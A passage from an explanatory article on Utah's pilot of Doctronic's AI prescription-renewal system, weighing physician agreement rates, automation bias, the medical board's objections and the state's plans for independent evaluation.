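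The reviewers' independence is also in doubt, because they are Doctronic's own physicians and the company wants to reach the phase in which it no longer needs them to approve each renewal. That doesn't mean they were lenient, and they held back 9% of the recommended renewals. But they were reviewing recommendations the system had already made, and they relied on information it had gathered. If the system never asked the 78-year-old about black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, a reviewer reading the chat would see nothing wrong.

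People also tend to go along with a computer's suggestions (*automation bias*). In Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, more than half of the tool's harmful recommendations ended up in clinicians' final notes. A physician in Utah who reads a tidy summary ending in "renew" may approve a prescription they would have questioned if they had started from the patient's record. Automation bias may also lead two physicians who read that summary to agree with each other.

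Doctronic could measure this effect by having some physicians decide on a renewal before they see the system's recommendation, preferably after speaking to the patient and reading the medical record. It could also slip in invented requests in which the system wrongly recommends renewal, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only half, their 91% agreement would be poor evidence that the other recommendations were safe.

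Agreement becomes even less informative if the company adjusts the system to raise it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines where reviewers found it too cautious. This is a reasonable way to spare patients delays, but it would raise the agreement rate even if the reviewers were wrong. According to TechTarget, state officials welcome the caution for now and say they aren't rushing to reduce it.

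### Whether a renewal is a reassessment

The strongest opposition came from the state's own medical regulators. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after its launch. It argued that every refill requires a physician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

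Doctronic takes nearly the opposite view. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company as arguing that renewing a blood pressure drug after two years without any change "doesn't require much clinical judgement". The company also pointed out that someone who can't get an appointment for three weeks may run out of tablets, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack.

State officials refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a physician still approves every renewal in phase one. They defend the pilot more fully in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Ordinary renewals often fall far short of the reassessment the board describes, since a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little review of each. Pharmacists in most states can already provide an emergency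 refill using only the record of past prescriptions.

This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the system with an ideal doctor, but it weakens the case for using agreement as the test. If physicians often approve renewals after a brief look, a system could agree with them by checking just as carelessly. The reviewers in the pilot may well be more careful, but then their decisions don't show how the system compares with ordinary practice.

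Officials also concede in the memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Pharmacy records would show that the 78-year-old had been collecting his apixaban, but might not show that his kidneys were failing or that he had just been in hospital with a bleed. The memorandum proposes that the system ask patients on anticoagulants about bruising, black stools, new painkillers and planned operations, and send anyone who answers yes to a physician. These patients would also need recent laboratory results, a visit to a physician after about 90 days and then a review twice a year. The state can check whether Doctronic follows such rules without measuring agreement.

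For patients in general, officials preferred to require only that Doctronic recommend that patients share their medical records or have a free video appointment. They could decline both and still get a renewal.

The pilot's safety record is encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, officials reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that they knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. But physicians approved every renewal, so the record can't show what would have happened without them. Officials also said they did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

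The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the system is safe to use independently. It wants evaluators to check whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some patient groups worse than others.

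The state has since started an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the board. No evaluation results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The original agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year.

Meanwhile, Utah has gone ahead with other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists projects with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. In its slides for the board, the state asked for help with about 40 more proposals. It also listed other ways it might decide what an AI system may do, including clinical trial evidence and a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor a system in practice much as hospitals supervise new doctors.
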